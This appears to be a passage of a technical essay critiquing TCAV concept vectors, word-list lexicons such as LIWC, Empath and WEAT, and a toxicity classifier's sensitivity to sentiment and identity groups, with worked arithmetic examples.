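The following objections to the tutorial are based on its printed examples and Captum's code, not on published criticism. Captum does say that it put the concepts together for demonstration.

First, the name of the concept fits the examples badly. "Love it" and "like it" contain verbs, and "so well" contains an adverb. "Antic" and "grotesque" are hardly praise, but they are synonyms of "fantastic" in its older sense of "bizarre", so they may have come from a thesaurus. A reader who sees only the label "positive adjectives" would not guess that "grotesque" helped to define it.

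The contrast set is a bigger problem. The ten printed concept examples each contain four to six full stops, while the ten printed poem fragments contain none. A linear classifier could separate these examples perfectly by detecting full stops alone. The poems also have old-fashioned vocabulary and many words that the network doesn't know. They aren't neutral in sentiment either, since "peaceful" and "worthless" both occur in them. The concept vector may therefore represent punctuation or modern English as much as praise. Using five contrast sets doesn't help, because all five differ from the concept examples in the same ways.

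Putting neutral adjectives such as "wooden" and "annual" at the same positions among the same full stops would remove most of these differences. Templates with controlled wording follow this principle. A simpler check is to replace the positive words with "awful" and "boring" and recompute the score. If the score stays high, the concept vector has little to do with being positive.

With only three test sentences, a TCAV score can take four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The sentences are also very similar, so a meaningless vector could easily get the same sign for all three. A score of 1 is therefore weak evidence about film reviews in general, and changing the contrast set doesn't make up for having so few sentences.

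The tutorial's significance test also exaggerates the evidence, because it compares the five scores for positive adjectives with the five for the neutral concept as if they were independent measurements. For a pair of concepts, Captum's default classifier returns one vector and its exact negative. A slope that is positive for one concept is therefore negative for the other, so the two scores add up to 1 unless a slope is exactly zero. In the documentation's sample output, they are 0.58 and 0.42.

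The effect on the p-value can be large. Suppose the five scores for positive adjectives are 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A test of whether their average differs from 0.5 gives p = 0.13. The tutorial's test instead compares them with their mirror images, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and gives p = 0.03. The second result falls below the tutorial's threshold of 0.05 only because the test counts the same five measurements twice.

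The low TCAV score for the unfavourable sentences is also odd. The network has only one output, and the tutorial uses its slope for both groups of sentences. If a higher output means a more favourable review, as is usual, the low score means that a small step towards "positive adjectives" would lower the output for most of the unfavourable sentences. A direction that stood for praise should raise the output in both groups. The slopes for the two groups may depend on different entries of the concept vector, because the network's filters respond most strongly at different windows in each group. In any case, the low score does not show that the network treats praise as evidence against a bad review.

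Some of these problems disappear when the examples are real sentences. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide to LIT, a Google tool for inspecting models, tests a BERT classifier of film reviews. The user searches the dataset for "acting", "actor" and "actress" and turns the 28 matching sentences into a concept. The concept's TCAV score for positive sentiment is about 0.91, while random sentences usually score near 0.5. A concept built from sentences with the word "music" has no significant effect.

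The concept examples and the random sentences come from the same reviews, so they don't differ in punctuation or period. But reviewers may mention acting mainly when they liked it, and the vector would then represent praise as well as acting. LIT warns of the same problem for "music". Counting the favourable sentences among the 28 would be an easy first check. The guide recommends at least 15 examples per concept. With so few examples, the lack of a significant result for "music" is weak evidence that it has no effect.

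LIT also shows a more controlled comparison. The user takes all sentences with "actor", replaces the word with "actress", and trains a vector to separate the two versions. Kim and colleagues call a vector between two concepts a relative vector. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, punctuation and topic can't explain a difference. The test found no significant effect of the change on the sentiment score.

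### Averages instead of a classifier

One can compute a concept vector without training a classifier, either by averaging the activations of the concept examples or by subtracting the average activation of the contrast examples from that average. The two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose a layer has two activations. Its activations average (3, 2) over the concept examples and (1, 2) over the contrast examples, and the gradient for some text is (1, −2).

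| Direction | Entries | Slope in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the concept examples | (3, 2) | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Average of the contrast examples | (1, 2) | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Difference of the two averages | (2, 0) | 2 − 0 = +2 |

According to the plain average, the concept lowers the score. According to the difference, it raises it. The second activation is 2 in both sets and therefore contains no information about the concept, but it contributes −4 to the plain average. Subtracting the contrast average removes this shared part. (The slopes here are for directions of unequal length, which doesn't affect their signs.)

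The example also shows why random texts can have a TCAV score of 0 under plain averaging. Large random sets of similar texts will have averages near (1, 2). For averages of (1.1, 2) and (0.9, 2.1), the slopes are −2.9 and −3.3. If the other test texts have similar gradients, their slopes are also negative, and every random set scores 0. If the gradients had the opposite sign, every random set would score 1. Neither score shows that random text affects the class, and 0.5 is the wrong null value for this method.

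Subtracting one random average from the other gives (0.2, −0.1), and the slope is 0.4. If the two sets swap roles, the slope is −0.4. The choice of which random set serves as the concept is arbitrary, so positive and negative slopes are equally likely, and the scores average 0.5 over many pairs. The same argument applies to a classifier trained on two random sets. A single pair can still score 0 or 1, so estimating the null value requires many runs. Nicolson and colleagues found that the null value was often very close to 0.5.

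A classifier and a difference of averages can also give slopes with opposite signs. Suppose that within each set the two activations have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. Fisher's discriminant, a classical formula for the best linear separation, then gives the direction (1, −0.8) instead of (1, 0). The classifier subtracts some of the second activation, which cancels variation unrelated to the concept. For a text with gradient (1, 2), the difference of averages (2, 0) gives a slope of +2, while the classifier's direction gives 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The classifier's weights are good for recognising the concept, but they don't necessarily describe how activations change when the concept appears.

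Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, worked out when the two methods agree. Their vector points from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples, the same direction as the difference of averages. It matches Fisher's discriminant if both sets follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread in every direction. They argue it also matches the usual classifier, a support vector machine, when there are many more activations than examples. In seven image networks, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

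Averaging produced much more stable vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept images the same and changed the random images 30 times. The average similarity between the vectors was 0.60 to 0.83 for averaging, depending on the network, and 0.22 to 0.45 for support vector machines. Both methods recognised the concept about equally well, and averaging took about a forty-sixth of the time. According to *E-TCAV* (2026), support vector machines are less stable because they depend on the examples closest to the boundary, which change with every random sample. Some of the instability also comes from randomness in how Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the machines.

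A more stable method would not fix Captum's example, because every poem fragment would still lack the full stops. A difference of averages, for instance, would probably detect the punctuation more reliably.

### How much the scores vary

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance in a concept vector due to the choice of random examples falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of those examples. Experiments with images, tables, text, and combined images and text supported this result.

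The variance of TCAV scores, however, often falls at first and then levels off, which Wenkmann and Garreau attribute to borderline inputs. If a text's S(x) is close to zero, a slight change in the vector can reverse its sign, so the text switches between counting fully and not counting at all. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that stable vectors don't guarantee stable scores.

In one experiment, the researchers extended Captum's material, using hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives and a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews. They increased N, the number of random examples, from 10 to 300 and fitted a curve to the variance of the TCAV score. In one layer, the curve levelled off at 0.0226, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. Even with unlimited random examples, two runs could easily give scores of 0.5 and 0.7. In an earlier layer, the standard deviation levelled off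 at about 0.08.

Averaging the TCAV score over several runs makes it more stable, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Twenty-five runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.03. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random examples among many runs to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable vector, they recommend computing it as a difference of averages and using as many random examples per run as possible. They tested only stability, not whether the vectors represented the concepts they were named after.

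### Layers, related concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues examined three other weaknesses, mostly with artificial images whose colours, shapes and textures they controlled. First, each concept vector belongs to one layer, and vectors for the same concept in different layers are not equivalent. They would be equivalent if adding one to the earlier layer's activations always had the same effect as adding the other to the later layer's activations. Networks contain steps that make this practically impossible. For example, if a step sets negative numbers to zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 changes the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −5 changes nothing.

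As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. In one network, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for a class in one layer and lower it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised crosses with over 93% accuracy in both. The layers split evenly between positive and negative effects for only 5.5% of concept-class pairs with artificial images and 2.1% with photographs. But for 23% of pairs with artificial images and 14% with photographs, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the majority.

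The score also depends on the choice of layer. If, after that layer, the network only takes a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every input, so all slopes have the same sign and a single vector can only score 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers, while the general advice for LIT is to use the layer closest to the prediction. In Captum's network, two steps after the filters allow the gradient to differ between sentences.

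The second weakness is entanglement, which means that a vector for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. They consider this score misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. That is reasonable evidence that the network didn't need red, but red could still have a small effect on the network's output for the class, and TCAV counts small effects.

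Concepts that exclude each other can also become entangled. In the artificial images, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from the vectors for "blue" and "green". Similarly, part of the effect of a vector for positive adjectives might come from the absence of negative ones.

The third weakness, which Captum tried to prevent, is dependence on position. When the researchers trained a vector on images with stripes in the left half, it represented stripes on the left, and its TCAV scores differed from those of a vector for stripes on the right. One can detect this by arranging the vector's entries into a map by image location and comparing their overall size across locations. Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same dependence in transformers, where such a map isn't available.

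A medical example shows how much the contrast set can matter. Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, for concepts that dermatologists use. The linear classifiers reached only 50% to 65% accuracy with random contrast images, and 60% to 75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. But with the expert-marked images, vectors with opposite meanings, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared a contrast set. Although the TCAV scores looked plausible to them and were often consistent across layers, the researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. Random contrast texts have also given irreproducible results in work on implicit anti-Asian abuse.

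Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and checking for dependence on position. They also report how accurately each linear classifier recognises its concept. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting inputs by their similarity to the vector and looking at the most and least similar ones. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

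*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) shows how practice has changed. It describes an audit with 20 runs per concept, in two layers of each of three networks. The random images came from the same pool as the concept images, which makes irrelevant differences between the two less likely. Another 20 runs compared random sets with each other to measure the null value. The audit reported how far the average score was from that value, and corrected the p-values for testing seven concepts at once.

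Most of these checks would be easy to run on Captum's film-review classifier. One could train a second vector on negative adjectives among full stops and compare it with the first. If the two point in nearly the same direction, they mostly represent the full stops. Arranging the first vector's 400 entries by window would show whether some positions dominate. Sorting a few hundred real review fragments by their similarity to that vector would show whether the top fragments contain praise or just a lot of punctuation.

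## Family as a list of words

Psychologists were counting family words in texts long before anyone computed a concept vector. They use lexicons, which sort words into categories such as anger, money and family so that a program can count how often each category occurs. Researchers have made quite different lists for family, even though it seems easy to define with everyday words for relatives. Some of these lists contain words that make later measurements misleading.

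### Two lexicons

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that psychologists have used for decades. Its family category consists mainly of words for relatives, such as "daughter", "dad" and "aunt". A text's score is the percentage of its words that belong to the category. "My aunt lives with my dad" has two family words out of six, so it scores 33%.

Empath, a free alternative, also has a family category, one of about 200 ready-made ones. As Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) explain in *Empath*, the software builds a category from two to five seed words. It adds their embeddings to the embedding of the category's name:

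query(c, S) = v(c) + Σ v(t)

Here c is the category's name, S is the set of seed words, t is each seed word in turn, and v gives a word's embedding. For clothing, the sum is v(clothing) + v(shirt) + v(hat). The software then collects the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to this sum. The embeddings come from 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction, which the researchers chose because it describes feelings and physical surroundings explicitly. Three crowdworkers then rate each candidate word, and it stays in the category if two or more find it at least weakly related.

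The choice of seeds can change what a category covers. The seeds for "death" were "bury", "coffin", "kill" and "corpse". When Fast and colleagues removed "kill", the category lost words such as "war" and "murder". A family category could lose adoption and fostering in the same way if none of its seeds were related to them.

To validate Empath, the researchers compared its word counts with LIWC's on 12 shared categories and found an average correlation of 0.906. The categories included home and work but not family. The researchers chose the seed words for this comparison to match LIWC's categories as closely as possible, so the result shows that the procedure can reproduce an existing list. This is weak evidence that either list covers its concept. The crowdworkers made little difference to the correlation. They removed "semester" from the work category, although LIWC includes it there and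 a student might well do the same.

Categories can also overlap. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) point out in *Bad Seeds*, a study of word lists used to measure bias, that Empath's "domestic work" list includes "family", "parent", "mom" and "mum" as well as "laundry" and "vacuum". If someone used this list to test whether novels associate mothers with housework, every mention of "mom" would count as a mention of housework, so the test would find an association even if the mothers in the novels never did any housework.

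### Family against career

The most influential family list has only eight words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used it to introduce the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words as quickly as they can. If people are faster when female names and family words share a key than when female names and career words do, psychologists infer that they associate women with family. WEAT uses the cosine similarity of embeddings instead of reaction times.

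The word lists came from an online version of the psychological test:

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Male names (X) | John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill |
| Female names (Y) | Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna |
| Career words (A) | executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career |
| Family words (B) | home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives |

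For each name w, the test subtracts its average similarity to the family words from its average similarity to the career words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the difference between the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

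Here is an example with invented numbers and two names per group. If the male names have s values of 0.06 and 0.04 and the female names −0.10 and −0.06, the averages are 0.05 and −0.08. The difference is 0.13, the standard deviation of the four values is 0.067, and d is 1.94.

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe embeddings that other researchers had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text, and found an effect size of 1.81 (p < 0.001). With embeddings made from Google News, the effect size was 1.89. The corresponding effect size in about 39,000 human participants was 0.72.

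Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the human figure reflects variation in reaction times and theirs reflects variation between words. The figures therefore don't show that the embeddings are more than twice as biased as people. The WEAT figure can't exceed 2, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the paper. A value of 1.81 is close to this limit and means that the s values of male and female names barely overlap. But the associations could be weak, since d would still be 1.94 if every s value in the example above were ten times smaller.

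The result also depends on both attribute lists. Suppose male names have an average similarity of 0.25 to career words and 0.20 to family words, while female names have 0.10 and 0.20. The two groups are equally close to family, so the whole difference comes from career. Under WEAT, female names would still lean towards family. One has to look at the four averages before subtracting to see which list the difference comes from.

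There are 12,870 ways to split these sixteen names into two groups of eight, and the p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the real one. The test rules out a lucky split of these names, but other family words might still have given a different result. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a more general criticism, a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

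Above all, the test compares embeddings with each other and involves no decision, so, like a probe, it can show that an association is encoded but not that a system uses it. For example, Bommasani and Liang (2022) found in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that, by their measure, GPT-2's internal representations had stronger social biases than its training data, but the text it generated didn't show this amplification.

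### How researchers choose their lists

The family list has eight words because the psychologists kept their online test short to hold volunteers' attention. They didn't need to cover family life as a whole. Caliskan and colleagues reused published lists so that nobody could accuse them of picking words to get the result they wanted. This is a good reason, but reusing lists guards only against biased word choice.

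Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias and traced where they came from. Seven papers took words from the texts under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five picked words by hand, with some papers using several methods. The papers often gave no rationale for their lists, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list.

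A word can also relate to more than one concept. Caliskan and colleagues include "family" in both their family list and their list of pleasant words, and "divorce" in their list of unpleasant words. Using these lists to test whether family words are pleasant would mean comparing "family" with itself, which gives a similarity of 1.

To see how much the choice of words matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on four collections of text:

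| Collection | Documents | Words |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles, April to June 2016 | 8,888 | 7.2 million |
| Wikipedia articles | 28,472 | 99.2 million |
| Goodreads reviews of romances | 197,000 | 24.9 million |
| Goodreads reviews of history and biography | 136,000 | 14.3 million |

They repeated the training on 20 random resamples of each collection to tell real differences from noise. They compared six lists for "female", though no rival lists for family, by measuring how similar each was to a set of unpleasant words. All six gave about the same answer in the romance reviews, but the answers varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so a scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions with different lists. Some of this variation is unsurprising, because one of the six lists consists of stereotyped occupations such as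 "nanny" and "socialite". But other researchers had published that list too, and someone in a hurry might have used it.

The career and family lists also did well on another measure, coherence, scoring 0.933 on Wikipedia. Coherence is the distance between two lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, when the whole vocabulary is ranked along the direction that separates the lists. Two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans scored 0.050 because they shared nearly all their names.

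High coherence shows that two lists are far apart, which is necessary for a useful comparison, but not that either list represents its concept. In the *New York Times*, a list of units of distance ("mile", "yards", "feet") and a list beginning "example, instance, purposes" had a coherence of 1.000 after rounding, even though they don't describe opposite concepts.

In 2022, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tried to reproduce these findings. The original code wasn't public, so they rewrote it, with much help by email from Antoniak. They again found that different lists for "female" gave very different measurements, and that similar lists had low coherence. Antoniak and Mimno had reported, from Wikipedia, that a single direction captures less of the difference between two lists when the lists are similar in meaning. The reproduction found the same trend in Wikipedia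 and the *New York Times*, but it was absent or slightly reversed in the two Goodreads collections. The vocabulary sizes also differed from the original ones. Neither discrepancy affects the main point that measurements depend on the list.

### What the words miss and what they catch by mistake

Wrong matches lower a list's precision, the share of its matches that are correct, and omissions lower its recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, checked some of LIWC's categories by hand on posts by eight users. For the worst categories, precision was 49.6% and recall was 41.7%. The sample was small, and the figures for family could be better because words such as "grandmother" have few other meanings.

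But many family words have other meanings. Mathematicians speak of families of functions, and designers speak of families of typefaces. A programming manual with sentences like "Every child node has one parent" gets a high family score. "Home" can also be a button on a website or a football team's own ground. Static embeddings such as GloVe's have a single vector for each spelling, so all these meanings of "home" affect its vector.

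"Father" is a more subtle case, because the priest's title comes from the family word and keeps some of its associations. GloVe's web vocabulary is case-sensitive, so "Father" and "father" have separate vectors, although "Father" can also mean a parent when it starts a sentence. Antoniak and Mimno converted all text to lower case, which merges the two. This is common and usually harmless, but in a collection with many articles about the Catholic Church it would move the vector for "father" towards religion.

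A text may use a family word in the right sense and still have little to do with family life. "The defendant's brother-in-law owned the warehouse" uses a kinship term only to identify someone. Conversely, "She still cuts his toast into triangles, though he is taller than she is now" is plainly about a mother and son, or people who live like them, but contains no word from the eight-word list or any reasonable list of relatives.

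Kinship terms work especially poorly for finding chosen families, people who support each other as relatives would but are not related by blood or marriage. In "When my parents threw me out, Dee gave me a key and a place at the table every Christmas", a word count finds "parents", but no listed word refers to Dee, who acts like family. Adding her name to the list would not help find other chosen families.

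The use of family words also varies by culture. In many communities, people call an unrelated older woman "auntie" out of respect. "Mama" means a mother's brother in Hindi, so an English lexicon applied to Indian messages in Roman letters could count uncles as mothers. Translation is also difficult, since Mandarin distinguishes eight kinds of cousin by age, sex and side of the family. Including "marriage" and "wedding" in the eight-word list also reflects a view of family centered on marriage. A longer list would fix some of these omissions, but each added word has other meanings of its own.

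### Building a family concept for a contextual model

In a contextual model such as BERT, a word's activations depend on its context, so those for "father" can in principle distinguish a priest from a parent. Bommasani and Liang describe two ways to use such activations to measure bias. The first averages a word's activations over all the contexts in which it occurs, which again gives a single vector per word and mixes the word's senses in proportion to their frequency. In the second, people label a sample of contexts, and a linear classifier trained on these labels can then label more contexts.

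The following example, which is not from a published study, adapts the second approach to the concept of family. Suppose a housing office uses a BERT classifier to mark messages from tenants as urgent, and an auditor wants to know whether mentions of family raise the urgency score.

The auditor first writes a definition, such as "a lasting tie of kinship or care between particular people". This settles in advance that Dee counts as family and a parent company doesn't. Two people then label every example by it without seeing each other's labels, and the auditor discards or rewrites the sentences they disagree on.

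The auditor next picks twelve family words that also have a common second sense. Eight are for training ("father", "parent", "family", "sister", "child", "home", "marriage" and "uncle") and four are for testing ("mother", "brother", "cousin" and "relative"). Clearer words, such as "grandmother", would make the task too easy. If "grandmother" appears only in family sentences, a linear classifier can learn to recognise the word and ignore everything else.

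Each training word goes into 20 sentences in its family sense and 20 in another sense, 320 in all. Where possible, the two versions share most of their wording:

| Family sense | Other sense |
|---|---|
| My father is moving out on Friday. | Father Doyle is moving out on Friday. |
| A parent has to sign the form. | The parent company has to sign the form. |
| Her family has three new members. | The typeface family has three new members. |
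| My sister's building has no heating. | Our sister building has no heating. |

Every word occurs equally often on both sides, so a program that only checks for these words would score 50%. But the other senses appear mostly in sentences about business, religion and technical matters, so the classifier could learn "not about business" instead of family. To prevent this, the auditor needs some family sentences set in offices and churches, such as "My father sings in the choir". Happy and unhappy sentences should also be equally common in both senses, or the concept vector may represent warmth instead of family.

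The auditor then adds 80 family sentences without any kinship terms, like the one about the toast, and 80 similar sentences about neighbours, colleagues or strangers. The activation at the word "father" is good for telling the senses of "father" apart, but the sentence about the toast has no such word, so the auditor can instead use the marker token's activation from a middle layer, or average the activations of all tokens. Training a linear classifier on either gives a concept vector for family, as in TCAV.

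Testing matters more than any earlier step, and one overall accuracy figure isn't enough. The training sentences might all be about repairs and rent, while the new contexts are about noise and parking.

| Test sentences | Likely problem if accuracy is low |
|---|---|
| Training words, new sentences on the same topics | The classifier has memorised sentences, or the layer doesn't separate the senses |
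| Unseen words, same topics | The vector represents the eight training words |
| Training words, new topics | The vector depends on repairs and rent |
| Unseen words, new topics | The concept doesn't extend beyond the examples |
| No kinship terms, including chosen families | The vector represents kinship vocabulary, not family life |

Suppose accuracy is 95% on the first set and 62% on the second. The auditor could still report a result about those eight words, but shouldn't describe it as a result about "family". Accuracy on sentences about chosen families should be reported separately, because there will be few of them and a good average could hide a complete failure. The auditor can also retrain on random labels as a control, as careful studies do with probes.

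If the vector passes, the auditor can compute a TCAV score for urgency. The writing and labelling for this one concept probably take several days, compared with a minute for a word list. The list is good enough for an office that only wants to count how many messages mention relatives.

### Whether models and people anchor abstract words alike

A quicker option is to ask a language model to write the word list or the sentences. Whether this is wise depends partly on what the model associates with an abstract idea. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared the associations of 21 language models with those of people. Art, for example, may make people think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, as well as abstract ideas such as creativity.

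In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. A separate language model then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. For each kind, the researchers used a correlation to check whether the nouns that often drew such answers from people also drew them from the models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

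The best model averaged a correlation of 0.38, compared with an estimated figure of about 0.97 for two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The three leading models examined most closely gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer inner states and emotions. Newer models have appeared since, but size made no reliable difference among the 21, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

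The human answers came from a study of German nouns, while the models worked with English translations, which could account for some of the gap. But a second experiment, based on a different human study of 235 abstract words, gave almost the same result (0.37 against 0.92). Errors in sorting the answers don't explain the gap either. When two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

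The models did much better when they rated words instead of listing associations. They rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to emotion, morality, colour and eleven other dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with people's, compared with a human figure of about 0.87. Larger models did better. On the 93 words that both tasks shared, models reached 78% of the human figure in rating and 32% in listing. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these dimensions when asked about them directly but, when answering freely, don't draw on them as people do.

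The study tested models that generate text, so it doesn't show how a BERT classifier represents family. It is more relevant to the auditor's shortcut of asking a model for words about family. The model might list plenty of relatives and legal terms but little about worry, duty or waiting up for someone. It would probably be safer to collect the words and situations from people with different kinds of families and have the model rate how closely each fits the definition.

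## Negative sentiment in a toxicity classifier

A template, which is a fixed sentence with a slot for a word from the list, takes far less work than the hundreds of labelled sentences in the family example. In October 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues used one to test whether a toxicity classifier had learned negative sentiment, and whether it responded to sentiment in the same way when a sentence mentioned women, Muslims or disabled people.

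The researchers tested the RoBERTa classifier used in the earlier "terrible" and "wonderful" example. Unitary, a content-moderation company, had trained it on about 1.8 million comments from news websites. It scores comments for toxicity and six subtypes. The researchers left out severe toxicity, which had only eight clear training examples, and kept the other five subtypes: obscene, identity attack, insult, threat and sexually explicit.

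### Five hundred adjectives in one sentence

The adjectives came from a lexicon in which people had rated 20,000 English words for valence, or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The team rescaled the ratings from −1 to 1 and divided them into five levels. Words rated −0.75 or less were very negative, those between −0.75 and −0.25 were negative, and those between −0.25 and 0.25 were neutral, with two matching positive levels. For each level, the team took the 100 most frequent adjectives that could describe people and put each into the sentence "They are ___."

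The constant wording avoids the differences in topic, length and style found among real comments, and "they" refers to nobody in particular. Without more context, nobody can label the sentences as toxic or harmless, so they couldn't be used in an ordinary accuracy test.

The template can't control for what the adjectives share besides their valence. An adjective with a low valence rating can be an insult such as "stupid", a moral criticism such as "cruel" or a description of misfortune such as "lonely".

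For each level, the team computed 100 concept vectors, each the plain average of the marker token's activations over 50 sentences drawn at random from the 100. Any two vectors therefore share about 25 sentences and differ less than they would if each came from 50 new adjectives. The team calculated the TCAV scores on 1,000 random tweets and used two controls, one made of random tweets and one made of profane words in the same template.

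The team also appended the sentences to random tweets and recorded how much the predicted probabilities rose. This test doesn't use concept vectors.

| Concept | Toxicity: TCAV score | Toxicity: rise in probability | Insult: TCAV score | Insult: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
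| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Profane words | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Sentiment had almost no effect on the other four classes, where no sentiment level scored above 0.01. Profane words scored 0.75 for obscene and 0.70 for sexually explicit, so these classes could produce high scores for some words. Neutral adjectives raised the toxicity probability by only 0.01, so the sentence form did not cause the larger rises.

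Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a low TCAV score as a strong negative effect, and *α-TCAV* adds that slopes of exactly zero also give a score of 0. Neither interpretation fits this table, because random tweets also scored 0, as they can with plain averages. A 0 here means only that a concept scored no higher than random text. Positive adjectives might lower toxicity more than neutral ones do, but the scores can't show a difference because both are already at the bottom of the scale.

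The appended sentences are the best evidence that negative adjectives affect this classifier. But the rise of 0.12 for negative words is an average over 100 adjectives. Each might have raised the probability by about 0.12, or 20 insults might have raised it by 0.6 each while the other 80 had no effect. In the second case, the classifier would have learned to recognise insults, and "negative sentiment" would be the wrong name for the concept. The TCAV score for negative words also varied more between vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.26 compared with 0.04 for very negative words. This could mean that the choice of adjectives mattered, or that many tweets had slopes near zero. Results for individual adjectives would help to show which explanation is right.

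### Coherence or cancellation

According to Nejadgholi and colleagues, a high TCAV score indicates that a concept is important to the classifier and that the classifier has learned it as a coherent feature. To separate importance from coherence, they compared the very negative adjectives with a deliberately incoherent concept that mixed very negative and very positive adjectives.

| Concept | Toxicity: rise in probability | Toxicity: TCAV score | Insult: rise in probability | Insult: TCAV score |
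|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative and very positive mixed | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The two concepts raised the probabilities by similar amounts, but only the negative adjectives had high TCAV scores. The team concluded that the classifier had learned only the coherent concept as an important feature, and that TCAV can detect this while the rise in probability can't.

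Arithmetic explains both results without reference to coherence. Very negative sentences raised the toxicity probability by 0.22, and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01. An equal mix of the two should raise the probability by about 0.105, close to the measured 0.11.

The concept vectors are averages too, so the mixed vector is roughly halfway between the very negative and the very positive one. A slope along an average of two vectors is the average of their slopes:

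S_mixed(x) ≈ ½ [S_negative(x) + S_positive(x)]

Suppose the slopes for a tweet are 0.2 along the very negative vector and −0.5 along the very positive one. The mixed slope is their average, −0.15, so the tweet counts as 0. The slope along the very positive vector was never positive for any tweet, so it can easily cancel a positive slope along the very negative one. The probabilities don't cancel like this because a harmless tweet's toxicity probability starts near zero, and praise can hardly lower it.

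The same formula shows that an incoherent concept can have a high score. If two vectors both have positive slopes for a tweet, so does their average, however little their examples have in common. In the team's later results, "Black people are ___" with very positive adjectives scored 0.92 for toxicity, and "They are ___" with very negative adjectives scored 0.87. If the tweets were the same, at most 8% lacked a positive slope for the first vector and 13% for the second, so at least 79% had positive slopes for both. A concept that combines the two sets of examples should therefore score about 0.79 or more, even though praise for Black people and abuse of unspecified people don't form a coherent concept in the ordinary sense.

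The test shows that a TCAV score differs from an average rise in probability, but not that it measures coherence. A better test would build the vector from half of the negative adjectives, with neutral adjectives as the contrast set, and check whether the vector also identifies the other half. If every adjective in the second half also raised the toxicity probability, that would be good evidence that the classifier had learned something general about negative words.

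### When "they" became a group of people

The team then replaced "They" with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. These seven groups came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. "These people" and "These things" were the baselines. The TCAV scores for toxicity were as follows.

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
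|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
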